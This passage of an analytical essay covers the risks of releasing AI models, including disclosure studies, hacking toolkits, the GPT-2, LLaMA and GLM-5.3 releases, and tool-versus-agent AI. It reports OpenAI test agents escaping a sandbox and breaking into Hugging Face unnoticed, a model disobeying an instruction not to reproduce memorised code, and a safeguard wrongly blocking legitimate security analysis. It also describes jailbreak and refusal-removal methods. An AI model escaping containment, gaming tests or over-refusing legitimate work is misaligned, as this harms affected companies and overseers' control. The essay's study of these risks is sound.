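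Real groups read the same papers and run the same safety tests, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If their errors are perfectly correlated, the groups are all right or all wrong, and the number of groups makes no difference. In a simple intermediate case, the groups share a single verdict half the time and judge independently the other half. The last column gives the chance that a majority of five groups would wrongly vote for release.

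| Errors | At least one of 5 releases | At least one of 20 releases | A majority of 5 favours release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 88% | 0.9% |
| Shared half the time | 25% | 49% | 5% |
| Always shared | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Correlated errors therefore weaken the curse, but they also make consulting other groups less useful. A vote among five groups cuts the chance of a bad release from 41 per cent to under 1 per cent if their errors are independent, but it doesn't help if all five relied on the same faulty test. In that case, they would do better to find a different test.

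Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies besides voting. The groups could pool their evidence, although this is a problem when the evidence itself is dangerous. If they can't talk, each can require a higher estimate of the benefit before acting. In one worked example, where the true values and the errors each have a standard deviation of one unit, a lone decision-maker should go ahead on any estimate above zero. With two decision-makers, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. Groups could even agree to let their tallest member decide, which would be arbitrary but would remove the bias towards release.

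If everyone must agree, the most pessimistic group can block something good. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse.

Bostrom and colleagues also concede that history does not clearly support their view. Many advances came from people who ignored what their contemporaries thought. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials who had access to them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this its main argument. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars were once so deferential that some extra boldness helped.

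Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks that society often deals with the problem already. A chemist who is too hopeful about a new drug does little harm, because years of testing come afterwards. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and says that future AI fits all three. The important difference from the chemist's case is that nobody can recall weights or code once someone has published them, whereas testing can still stop a bad drug.

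### What happens after someone publishes a software flaw

Computer security is the only field with many measurements of the effects of publication. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang used 14 honeypots, which are computers put online to attract attackers. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact a honeypot, so attacks are easy to recognise. The researchers looked for attempts to exploit 328 randomly chosen flaws during nine periods of about a week each in 2002 and 2003.

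They compared how attacks on different flaws changed over time and estimated that publishing a flaw without a patch added 0.74 attacks per machine per day, while releasing a patch for an already public flaw removed 0.48. They estimated an increase of 0.25 when the flaw and patch were published together, but that figure is too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

Other calculations from the same data give different answers. In one, the effect of publication was only 0.11 attacks a day, and patches for known flaws increased attacks. In another, which allowed for the time since publication, patches again reduced attacks. Attackers went after only 44 of the 328 flaws, so a few frequently attacked flaws could easily change the results. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation, and a count of attempts doesn't measure how much damage they would have done elsewhere.

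Arora and colleagues also found that the first attack came an average of 40 days after publication if there was no patch, and 16 days if there was one. Patches probably help attackers by letting them compare the old and new code to see where the flaw was.

A much larger study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015), compared two ways of publishing flaws. In full disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells everyone at once, and in limited disclosure they tell the vendor or security companies first. The study drew on 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms, according to a summary published by LSE. It found that full disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more of the possible targets. The effect was larger in periods when people reported many flaws, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overworked defenders. The total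 number of attacks was about the same either way, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner.

The same number of attacks can do more harm if they come early, when fewer machines have been patched, which favours limited disclosure. However, the data, from 2006 and 2007, covered firms that had installed intrusion detectors and, according to a course summary from Temple University, had hired a company to monitor them. Smaller organisations may have fared worse. The study also compared two kinds of publication, so it can't show what would have happened if the finders had said nothing.

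Researchers at the security company Symantec studied zero-day flaws, which attackers use before the vendor knows about them. eWeek reported that they found attacks rose after disclosure, in some cases by a factor of 100,000. The increase is so large partly because there were very few attacks beforehand. Someone who knows of a secret flaw tends to save it for valuable targets, but once it is public, ordinary criminals use it on everyone. Secrecy therefore protected most people but harmed the few whom the first attackers targeted.

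Publication seems to speed up repairs. In a paper published in 2010, Arora and colleagues estimated that disclosing a flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Without that pressure, a vendor may leave a flaw unpatched for months while attackers quietly use it.

Owners still have to install the patch. *The Attack of the Clones*, a study of flaws in programs such as browsers and document readers, found that some people who patched one copy of a program stayed vulnerable because they had another, unpatched copy. For the typical flaw, at most 14 per cent of vulnerable machines had the patch when attack code appeared. Shevlane and Dafoe, who describe software as easy to defend, are therefore too optimistic about how readily people install patches, at least for programs that don't update themselves.

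Attack code probably helps attackers more than the announcement of a flaw does. In *Windows of Vulnerability*, Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000) followed three flaws from discovery until someone automated the attack, and concluded that automation, more than disclosure alone, set off widespread break-ins. Three flaws is a very small sample, but the conclusion fits the idea of the Goldilocks zone, because a script enables attacks by people who could not have worked from a description.

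### Metasploit and Cobalt Strike

Metasploit is a free, open-source toolkit that lets users choose from a collection of working attack code. H. D. Moore, an American security researcher, released it in 2003, and the security company Rapid7 bought it in 2009. Penetration testers use it to show an employer that a flaw is real, and security courses teach it, but criminals and government hackers use it too.

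A well-documented case is BlueKeep, a flaw in the remote-desktop service of older versions of Windows. Microsoft released a patch in May 2019, and Metasploit's developers published working attack code on 6 September. Microsoft later reported that crashes of the service rose from about 10 a day to about 100 a day starting on that date, probably because the code was unstable and often crashed the machine it attacked. By early November, researchers had caught criminals using the code to install programs that mined cryptocurrency.

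Some of the crashes may have come from testers checking their own machines, and owners had already had nearly four months to install the patch. Even so, the jump on the day of release is good evidence that people started using the code at once. It doesn't show how many owners patched because Metasploit had made the danger clear. Criminals often use published code much sooner than they did with BlueKeep. Honeypots run by the security company Trustwave recorded attacks on one flaw six days after somebody posted demonstration code, according to SC Media.

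Once a tester has got into a network, Cobalt Strike lets them control the machines they have taken over and move on to others, as a real intruder would. Raphael Mudge, another American security researcher, released it in 2012, and the company now called Fortra bought it in 2020. Unlike Metasploit, it is a commercial product that costs thousands of dollars a year for each user, and its owner screens buyers. Criminals have still used it heavily, mostly in pirated copies.

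Internet scans by the security company Recorded Future found more than 10,000 servers controlling malicious software in 2020. Cobalt Strike and Metasploit together accounted for about a quarter of them. Some of those servers must have belonged to testers, because a scan can't reliably distinguish a criminal's server from a tester's. Another company, Proofpoint, reported that the use of Cobalt Strike in attacks it saw on its own customers rose by 161 per cent between 2019 and 2020.

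Nobody has comparable figures for the benefit. Scans can find criminals' servers, but an attack prevented because a tester found a flaw and the company fixed it leaves nothing to count. Defenders also benefit when criminals use public tools, because they can buy or download the same software, learn what its traffic looks like and program their detectors to recognise it. This would be harder if every criminal wrote private tools. Neither the scans nor the tools' popularity with testers shows whether the tools do more good than harm.

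Screening buyers did not keep Cobalt Strike from criminals, but Fortra could take legal action over pirated copies because it had kept ownership of the code. In 2023 Fortra, Microsoft and an association of health-care organisations got a US court order against servers running pirated copies, partly on copyright grounds. The next year police and companies in several countries linked 690 IP addresses to criminal use, and service providers took down 593 of them. Fortra said in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80 per cent in two years.

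That is the company's own count, and some of the criminals had switched tools. Microsoft had already seen attackers adopting Sliver, a similar program that is free to download. Sliver's developers could not have brought the same copyright case, because their open-source licence lets anyone copy the program.

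## How have AI developers decided what to release?

Until 2019, AI researchers rarely argued about whether to publish a trained model. OpenAI and Meta then each tried to control the spread of a language model that only wrote text, OpenAI by delaying its release and Meta by choosing who could have it. By 2026, developers were using much the same two methods for models that could break into computers when connected to a scaffold.

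### GPT-2, LLaMA and gpt-oss

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any passage of text, and published only the smallest of its four versions. The company feared that people would use the largest to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It published a second version in May, a third in August and the largest on 5 November.

Many researchers disliked the delay. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making its work harder to reproduce. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two students at Brown University, published a reproduction the size of the largest GPT-2, and estimated that anyone could do the same for about $50,000 in computing costs. Their model, which was roughly as strong as OpenAI's, was public for ten weeks before OpenAI released its own.

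When OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, which it had held back for fear of misuse, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse of the smaller versions. In a survey by Cornell researchers, readers found the largest version's writing only slightly more credible than the previous version's. Either the danger was smaller than OpenAI had feared or the misuse was hard to detect, since readers can't easily tell that a model wrote a fake article. The delay gave outsiders time to study the smaller versions, but it could keep such a model from the public only until someone else spent $50,000 to train and release one.

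Meta tried choosing who received its models instead. On 24 February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down but couldn't get them all removed. Within weeks programmers were running the smallest version on laptops, and a team at Stanford had turned it into a chatbot for less than $600.

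The influenza specialists who met in Geneva in 2012 could not agree on who should read the H5N1 papers. Meta decided who should have LLaMA, but it gave everyone it approved a complete copy, so a single leak was enough to make the model public. In June 2023, two US senators wrote to the company to warn of fraud, spam and malicious software. Nobody seems to have measured how much of each the leak caused. In July, Meta let anyone download the next version, Llama 2, and allowed most commercial use.

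In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had delayed the release in July for more safety tests because weights can't be taken back once they are published. OpenAI's researchers assumed that somebody would try to make the models dangerous, so before the release they trained the larger one to be as good as possible at hacking and at tasks relevant to biological weapons. The result was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already offered to customers and did not rate as highly dangerous in either field. It was perhaps slightly better at biology than other open models.

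This was a better test than checking whether the model refuses harmful requests, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. But outsiders have years to find better training methods than OpenAI found before the release. The comparison with existing open models also depends on a baseline that rises with each release.

### Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release, as Chmura (2026) describes in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Mythos could also write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to steal data or take control of a machine. Anthropic warned that other developers would soon have equally capable models and might be less careful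 with them, so it tried to give defenders a head start.

Some of the early evidence about Mythos came from ExploitBench, a test that the security company Bugcrowd launched in May with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. The test gives a model a known flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model then tries to get through five stages of attack, the last of which lets it run any code. Mythos reached the last stage on 21 of 41 flaws, with occasional hints from people, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so on two, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* (2026).

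David Brumley, Bugcrowd's chief scientist, warned against assuming that Mythos would do as well against other kinds of software. He also pointed out that although GPT-5.5 was the weaker model, it had more opportunities to produce exploits because many more people could use it.

The members of Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). That count doesn't show how many of the flaws the software's owners had time to fix, or how many an attacker would have discovered. Programmers Anthropic had not selected had to wait for someone else to report the flaws in their software.

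### The attack on Hugging Face

Withholding a model stops outsiders from misusing it, but the model can still cause harm when its developer runs it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had not released broke into Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models. OpenAI was testing the agents in a sandbox, an environment that should have had no connection to the internet, but they got online and broke in with an exploit that nobody had seen before. No employee told the agents to do this, and nobody at OpenAI noticed for several days, according to Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*.

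Hugging Face's staff then tried to use Anthropic's Claude models to analyze the attackers' code, but the models' safeguards misclassified this as an attempt to write an exploit and blocked it, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The staff investigated with GLM-5.2 instead, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Perrigo writes that an open model also detected the break-in, but CBS News mentions the use of one only in the investigation.

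Supporters of open models emphasized this case. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argued that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, called that overstated, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Papadatos seems to be right about this case, because GLM-5.2 helped people understand an attack after it had happened. A closed provider could have given the same help if it had approved Hugging Face's staff in advance.

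Still, the incident in one respect weakens the case for keeping models closed. That case often assumes that developers control closed models and nobody controls open ones, but for several days in July OpenAI did not control its own. The agents attacked another company before OpenAI had published or deliberately launched them, so no decision about release could have prevented the attack.

### The July letter and Anthropic's answer

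The incident came at an awkward time for companies that publish weights, because Axios had just reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on the strongest Chinese models. On 24 July, a group of companies published an open letter asking the US government not to ban open-weight models. More than 70 companies eventually signed, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Google and OpenAI signed after the letter was published.

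The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They argued mainly that attackers will have advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar strength to detect attacks and practise against them. They also argued that more people can find and repair flaws in a model that anyone can examine. Three days later Nvidia and dozens of other companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to build open tools for defence. Nvidia said defenders respond more slowly when they can't run and adapt advanced AI on their own machines, and gave Hugging Face as its example.

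Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he had never called for a ban on open weights and would not support one. He wanted governments to test every model above a certain level of ability before release, whether open or closed, because he feared that attackers have a built-in advantage over defenders in hacking and biology. He also thought open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as to make them easier.

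Each side's position suits its business. Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models, and Anthropic sells access to models that its customers can't download. The two sides are closer than the publicity suggested, because the letter opposed a ban that Amodei didn't want either. But a required test could still stop a particular release, which for an open-weight developer would have much the same effect as a ban on that model.

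Amodei wrote that testing should determine whether open models are riskier. In November Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, said open models carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* If Princen is right, testing seems unable to settle the question, because the answer follows from the definition.

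### GLM-5.3, August 2026

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai planned to use the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, while selected security companies tried it in controlled environments. The company said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and offered to scan open-source projects for more. It also admitted that it would have no control over what people did with the weights once they were published. Z.ai published them at the end of August.

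Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai apparently had not planned for the model to become so much better at exploiting them. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2, released only two months earlier. Claude Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview, scored 78 per cent, but GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead of it on a test of finding flaws. A developer may therefore not know how dangerous its model is until training is over, when it has already spent the money and has rivals to keep up with.

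The article welcomed the release because anyone could now study the model, change it and run it on their own hardware. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

Two weeks was very little time for defenders. Z.ai warned organisations about flaws it had found, but system owners often take months to install a patch even when one exists. Nearly five months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, so if the two models are about equally dangerous, Anthropic's restriction gave defenders roughly five months.

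### Is GLM-5.3 as capable as Mythos Preview?

Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. On ExploitBench, the model produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent), and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (14 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference that small. Both percentages are much lower than Z.ai's figure of 54.4 because they count only complete exploits. According to Z.ai's description of the model, *GLM-5.3* (2026), its figure includes partial progress and combines everything the model achieved across three versions of each task.

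Anthropic also gave the models 100 tasks in which they had to take control of a running program. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, GLM-5.3 succeeded at four, Mythos Preview at six, and two other well-known open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at none. GLM-5.2 also succeeded at none.

The tests with human researchers are more worrying, because in one of them GLM-5.3 found several browser flaws that nobody had reported. It combined them into an exploit that could read any file on the computer of someone who visited a malicious web page. The model worked for about a day, and a researcher spent less than an hour directing it. In another test, a researcher gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome. The model combined them into a working exploit in eight hours,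 with 20 minutes of human attention and at a cost of $20.40.

That was the price on Z.ai's own service, where the company could notice an attacker. An attacker who wants privacy has to rent or buy the hardware to run the model, and the full GLM-5.3 needs a lot of it. These were also single sessions with skilled people, so they don't show how often a beginner would succeed.

Anthropic had incentives to find GLM-5.3 alarming. Z.ai, the model's developer, competes with Anthropic at lower prices. Anthropic was also considering a stock-market listing and had been asking governments to test models like this one. Results from other evaluators therefore matter more than usual here.

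The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had published an assessment on 17 September, before Anthropic did. It called GLM-5.3 the open-weight model most capable of hacking so far, and put it about four months behind the best American models. Mythos Preview was four months old when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, so the two assessments agree fairly well. In a clearly similar result, the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag of slightly earlier open models at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

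In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.3 solved 40 per cent of the tasks on one set of problems and less than 10 per cent on two others, according to IlSoftware.it's *Anthropic* (2026). It's hard to see why CAISI, which belongs to a government that competes with China, would exaggerate a Chinese model's strength and then place it behind the American ones. Some of those American models were open only to approved users, so GLM-5.3 may have been the most capable hacking model available to a criminal whom no company would approve.

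Epoch AI, a research institute that doesn't sell models, got a result similar to Anthropic's browser exploit. It used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could copy files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has long supported open models, points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that an attacker would still have to get people to visit the site. He cites the exploit as an example of how many conditions must be met before a flaw does any harm.

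Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks, each with several interdependent steps. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model completed three at least once and refused none. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. The company had first seen this level of progress in a closed model in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3.

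Irregular also found that memory may have inflated some scores. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs it examined, the model had reproduced some of the program's code from memory. A model that remembers the original code can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this doesn't help it find flaws that were already in the original. When Irregular forbade the model to write out remembered code, the model often did so anyway. Closed models rely on memory too, so this doesn't explain why GLM-5.3 did nearly as well as Mythos. Memory also can't account for most of what Anthropic and Epoch AI found, because they used the model on real browsers.

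Together, the tests support Anthropic's claim that GLM-5.3 was about as good as Mythos Preview at writing exploits in a laboratory, but they don't show that it was as good as the closed models available by then.

### How much Z.ai's safeguards were worth

GLM-5.3 refused when Anthropic asked it directly to do something malicious. Simple changes to the request got it to take part in a simulated attack 64 per cent of the time with one approach and 92 per cent with another. Anthropic didn't run the code the model wrote, so the figures measure how often it complied, not how often an attack would have worked. The company said its own safeguarded models did not comply under the same conditions.

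With the weights, Anthropic could also alter the model. This took about $4,400 of computing, and an experienced team would have needed roughly a quarter as much. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* (2026) reports that the altered model refused only 3, 2 and 12 per cent of the requests in three standard sets of harmful requests. The altered model did about as well as the original on tests of scientific ability. Most attackers would not have to pay for the computing, because several developers published altered versions within days of the release.

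None of this should have surprised Z.ai, because CAISI (2026) had warned of it in its July assessment of GLM-5.2. Z.ai spent part of two weeks strengthening safeguards, but this probably did little to stop determined attackers. Its warnings to software owners were likely more useful, because a patched flaw stays patched even if someone modifies the model.

Closed models have weak safeguards too. The Next Web reported that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of ways around the safeguards on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can fix the models they run, and every customer then gets the fixed version.

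### The disclosures of October 2026

Between 16 and 23 October, researchers and companies disclosed five serious security problems in widely used software and services, and people in the field began calling the month Black October. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* follows what happened to each. The table also includes an earlier GitLab flaw that attackers were trying to use at the same time.

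| What was affected | When owners could get a fix | Known attacks by the end of October |
|---|---|---|
| PHP, a language that runs about 70% of websites | 21 October | Many attempts; attackers took over 24 firewalls |
| Brotli, a decoder built into Node.js and other software | 21 October | US officials list it as exploited, with few public details |
| Plex, a home media server | Early August | Attackers installed programs that mine cryptocurrency |
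| GitLab, a site for storing and building code | 21 October | None reported |
| GitLab, earlier flaw | 12 October | Attempts, including one on the Alpine Linux project |
| eMudhra, a company that vouches for websites' identity | 17 October, when Chrome blocked the weak keys | None confirmed |

Closed models did much of the work of finding the flaws. The security company Calif discovered the PHP flaws with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it used through Daybreak, a programme for approved defenders. Google's security company Wiz also found them, using its own models, as Sundararajan explains in *Black October*. People had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible, but hadn't been able to make one work. PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying problem for two years without treating it as urgent, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known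 two years ago* (2026). They had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

The attacks on PHP followed the publication of a finding, which is the oldest kind of release. Details leaked before the patch was ready, and on the same day OpenAI announced that it had found critical flaws in PHP. The head of the internet company Cloudflare said that attempted attacks rose from thousands to millions. Amazon had recorded one attempt four days before the official disclosure and couldn't tell how the attacker had learned enough to make it.

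Few of the attempts seem to have worked. The exploit has to suit the website's version of PHP and the software around it, so an attacker can't run the same program against every site. Wiz had seen no complete successes among the systems it monitors. The security company Dream Research found one successful campaign, in which attackers broke into 24 firewalls in four countries. It saw signs that they had used AI-assisted tools but had no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit.

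In *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, Hacktron, which uses AI to find flaws, tested whether five models could adapt the exploit to a new target. It gave them a working version of the exploit and an isolated copy of a real website program. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in a little over six. GLM-5.3 got the exploit to run locally but had not broken into the target after more than 20 hours. Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never completed the first step. The test covered only one exploit and one target, but it suggests that in October attackers with only open models would still have needed considerable skill.

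Hackers do use open models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that CrowdStrike, another security company, said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. In August, researchers at Dream had reported an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source agents. Neither report shows what the attackers could have done without the open software, so neither measures its marginal risk.

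The evidence doesn't support blaming the October disclosures on open models, and it supports only weak claims about the attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI can check their records and report that a customer misused a model, but nobody keeps such records when an attacker runs GLM-5.3 on a private machine, so investigators would probably miss much of the harm from open models even if it were common.

The number of disclosed flaws also does not measure how much damage anyone suffered. A sudden rise in disclosures can mean that defenders are finding old flaws faster. In the first week after the PHP patch, the number of vulnerable machines visible from the internet fell by about 67 per cent, according to Wiz. But nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one.

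### Would an open Mythos have been tolerable?

A few weeks before these disclosures, Lambert had argued that the warnings about Mythos were wrong. GLM-5.3 had reached the same level of ability, its weights had been public for over a month, and little seemed to have changed. He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. He thought this would have led to more attacks and sped up existing trends, but not created a completely new level of danger. He also said that people who predicted unprecedented harm from open models had at last made a falsifiable prediction.

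On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it. He expected an expensive period in which the software industry would have to change how it works, and he no longer thought "fine" was the right word for that. He gave more credit to people who had predicted instability but not collapse. He still thought some warnings had gone too far, such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin's statement that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of Mythos. Lambert said he isn't a security expert.

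Lambert's original argument has a problem regardless of the October news. GLM-5.3's weights came out after defenders had spent nearly five months using Mythos and other closed models to look for flaws. If Mythos had been released openly in April, attackers would have had it before defenders did any of that work. If little happened in September, that may be partly because the delay Lambert considered unnecessary helped. It's hard to say how much it helped, because nobody knows how many of the flaws that Project Glasswing found would have mattered.

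A month was also a short time to wait. Researchers caught criminals using Metasploit's BlueKeep code about two months after its publication, even though that code was ready to run. Attackers who download a large model first have to find hardware for it, build or borrow a scaffold, and learn what it can do.

By mid-November, GLM-5.3 had been public for eleven weeks, and no one had publicly traced a major attack to it. This is some evidence against the most extreme predictions of disaster, but not much against Anthropic's claim that the consequences "could be severe" as such models spread.

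### Chinese developers become more cautious

By November several Chinese developers had changed what they released. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent removed some hacking abilities from its Hy4 model before publishing it, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba announced the newest version of its main model, Qwen, without publishing the weights. In October China's commerce ministry had proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, so the companies may have been anticipating the ban as well as worrying about harm.

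Removing an ability from an open-weight model makes more sense than teaching the model to refuse. An attacker who strips out the refusals gets a model that can already write exploits, but restoring a missing ability means training the model again, which takes more skill and money. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, considers removal a good balance between cost and effectiveness but not a complete solution. Removal may also make the models less useful to defenders. The companies say their models have become better at defence, but GLM-5.3 became good at exploiting flaws while Z.ai was training it to find them, which suggests that the two skills are hard to separate.

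Lawfare has published an argument that governments can't keep such models from criminals and should work on securing their systems instead. This argument is most convincing if at least one capable developer always keeps publishing. If Tencent, Moonshot and Alibaba all hold something back, the next open model as strong as the best closed ones may take longer to arrive, and defenders will have more time. But just one other company could end the delay, as Gokaslan and Cohen did with GPT-2.

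## What can an agent do that a tool cannot?

Tencent and Moonshot tried to take a dangerous skill out of their models. A developer could instead leave out the ability to act, by building an AI that only gives advice and letting people carry it out. Karnofsky (2012) proposed this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, before any of today's agents existed. He was explaining why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend a group that studied the dangers of very intelligent machines. He complained that the group assumed such machines would be agents, when their makers could build them as tools.

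### Tool AI and agent AI

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky thought that a tool and an agent both start by working out which action would do best on some measure, given the available data. The tool then reports that action and the reasons for it, while the agent carries it out. Programmers can usually separate working out the action from carrying it out, so he expected they could get most of the benefit of a very intelligent machine without letting it act.

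By this standard, even Metasploit isn't purely a tool, because it carries out the attack its user selects. But like Google Maps, it then stops and waits for a person.

Karnofsky knew that somebody might build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals. He thought the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents, but he did not discuss whether people should publish the code.

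The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose to agents in competition. One reason is that waiting for people limits how fast a tool can work. If people account for half the time a process takes, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed of the process, and if they account for a tenth, the limit is ten times. People may also stop being much help in checking the software's work. In chess played by teams of a person and a program, people at first improved the program's play, but from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a wrong click.

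The test in which GLM-5.3-Flash worked for eight hours with 20 minutes of a researcher's attention gives an idea of how much a person now slows the work down. Removing the researcher would have saved at most 20 minutes, so speed alone was a poor reason to do it. The same researcher could in principle have supervised 24 such jobs at once. If the model had finished the work in ten minutes, the researcher's part would have taken longer than the model's.

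Gwern's other reason is that acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which data to examine, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to run next. It can also choose not to act and do whatever a tool does, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool if it has learned when to hold back. *Tools want to become agents* argues separately that somebody who asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal will want the plan to make good use of everything they have, including the AI itself, so the best plan may be to put the AI to work.

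Events have partly supported both writers. A language model that only answers questions is close to what Karnofsky had in mind, and a programmer who wants to keep it that way can leave off the scaffold. But programmers added scaffolds as soon as the models were good enough, as Gwern would have expected. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, also questioned picturing advanced AI as a single agent with a goal. But *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that wanting a docile tool isn't enough to get one, because training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent. Either way, someone who receives a very good published tool may have only the second of Karnofsky's steps left to write.

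### A test for a difference in kind

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, declined to draw a line between agents and other software. They listed four traits that make a system more of an agent, especially in combination:

- underspecification, or how far it can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so
- directness of impact, or how far its actions affect the world without a person in between
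- goal-directedness, or how far it behaves as if its makers built it to achieve a measurable objective
- long-term planning, or how far its decisions depend on one another over time

A search engine used for a literature review has little of any of these, because the user types the queries, chooses the papers and writes the summary. A system that takes only the topic and returns the finished review has more. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but Chan and colleagues don't count them as agents, because the robots affect only the product in front of them.

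Even if agency comes in degrees, releasing an agent may differ in kind from releasing a tool, because a premise can become false at some point along a scale. For example, an operator may review fewer and fewer of a system's actions, and once she reviews none, it is no longer true that a person checks what the system does.

Releasing an agent differs in kind from releasing a tool if some argument for openness works for the tool but fails for the agent because one of its premises becomes false. The argument must fail outright, not just weaken, and the agent's agency must cause the failure. If a good enough tool would also defeat the argument, the failure doesn't distinguish agents from tools.

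This section compares publishing an agent with publishing a tool, and launching an agent with running a tool oneself, which free-software advocates also want people to be free to do. Five arguments for openness rely on premises that an agent might make false.

| Argument for openness | Premise | What an agent may change |
|---|---|---|
| Few people can misuse a dangerous publication | Misuse takes skill and labour that most people lack | The agent supplies both |
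| Users decide what to do with software | A person decides on each use | The agent decides after the launch |
| People can repair faults in open software | Somebody controls each running copy | A copy may run on unattended |
| Openness spreads power among many groups | The groups don't all fail together | Their agents have the same faults |
| The law can deal with people who do wrong | Somebody can find out who did wrong | Several people each had a small part in the harm |

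The usual reply in each case is that some older technology did the same thing. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the marginal-risk framework, defend this general outlook in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A 2026 response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that they infer too much from AI's gradual spread, since effects can start gradually and still be unprecedented. The older technology cited also differs from case to case. A toolkit supplies skill but stops when its user does, while an automated trading program keeps running but can only trade.

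### An agent supplies skill and labour

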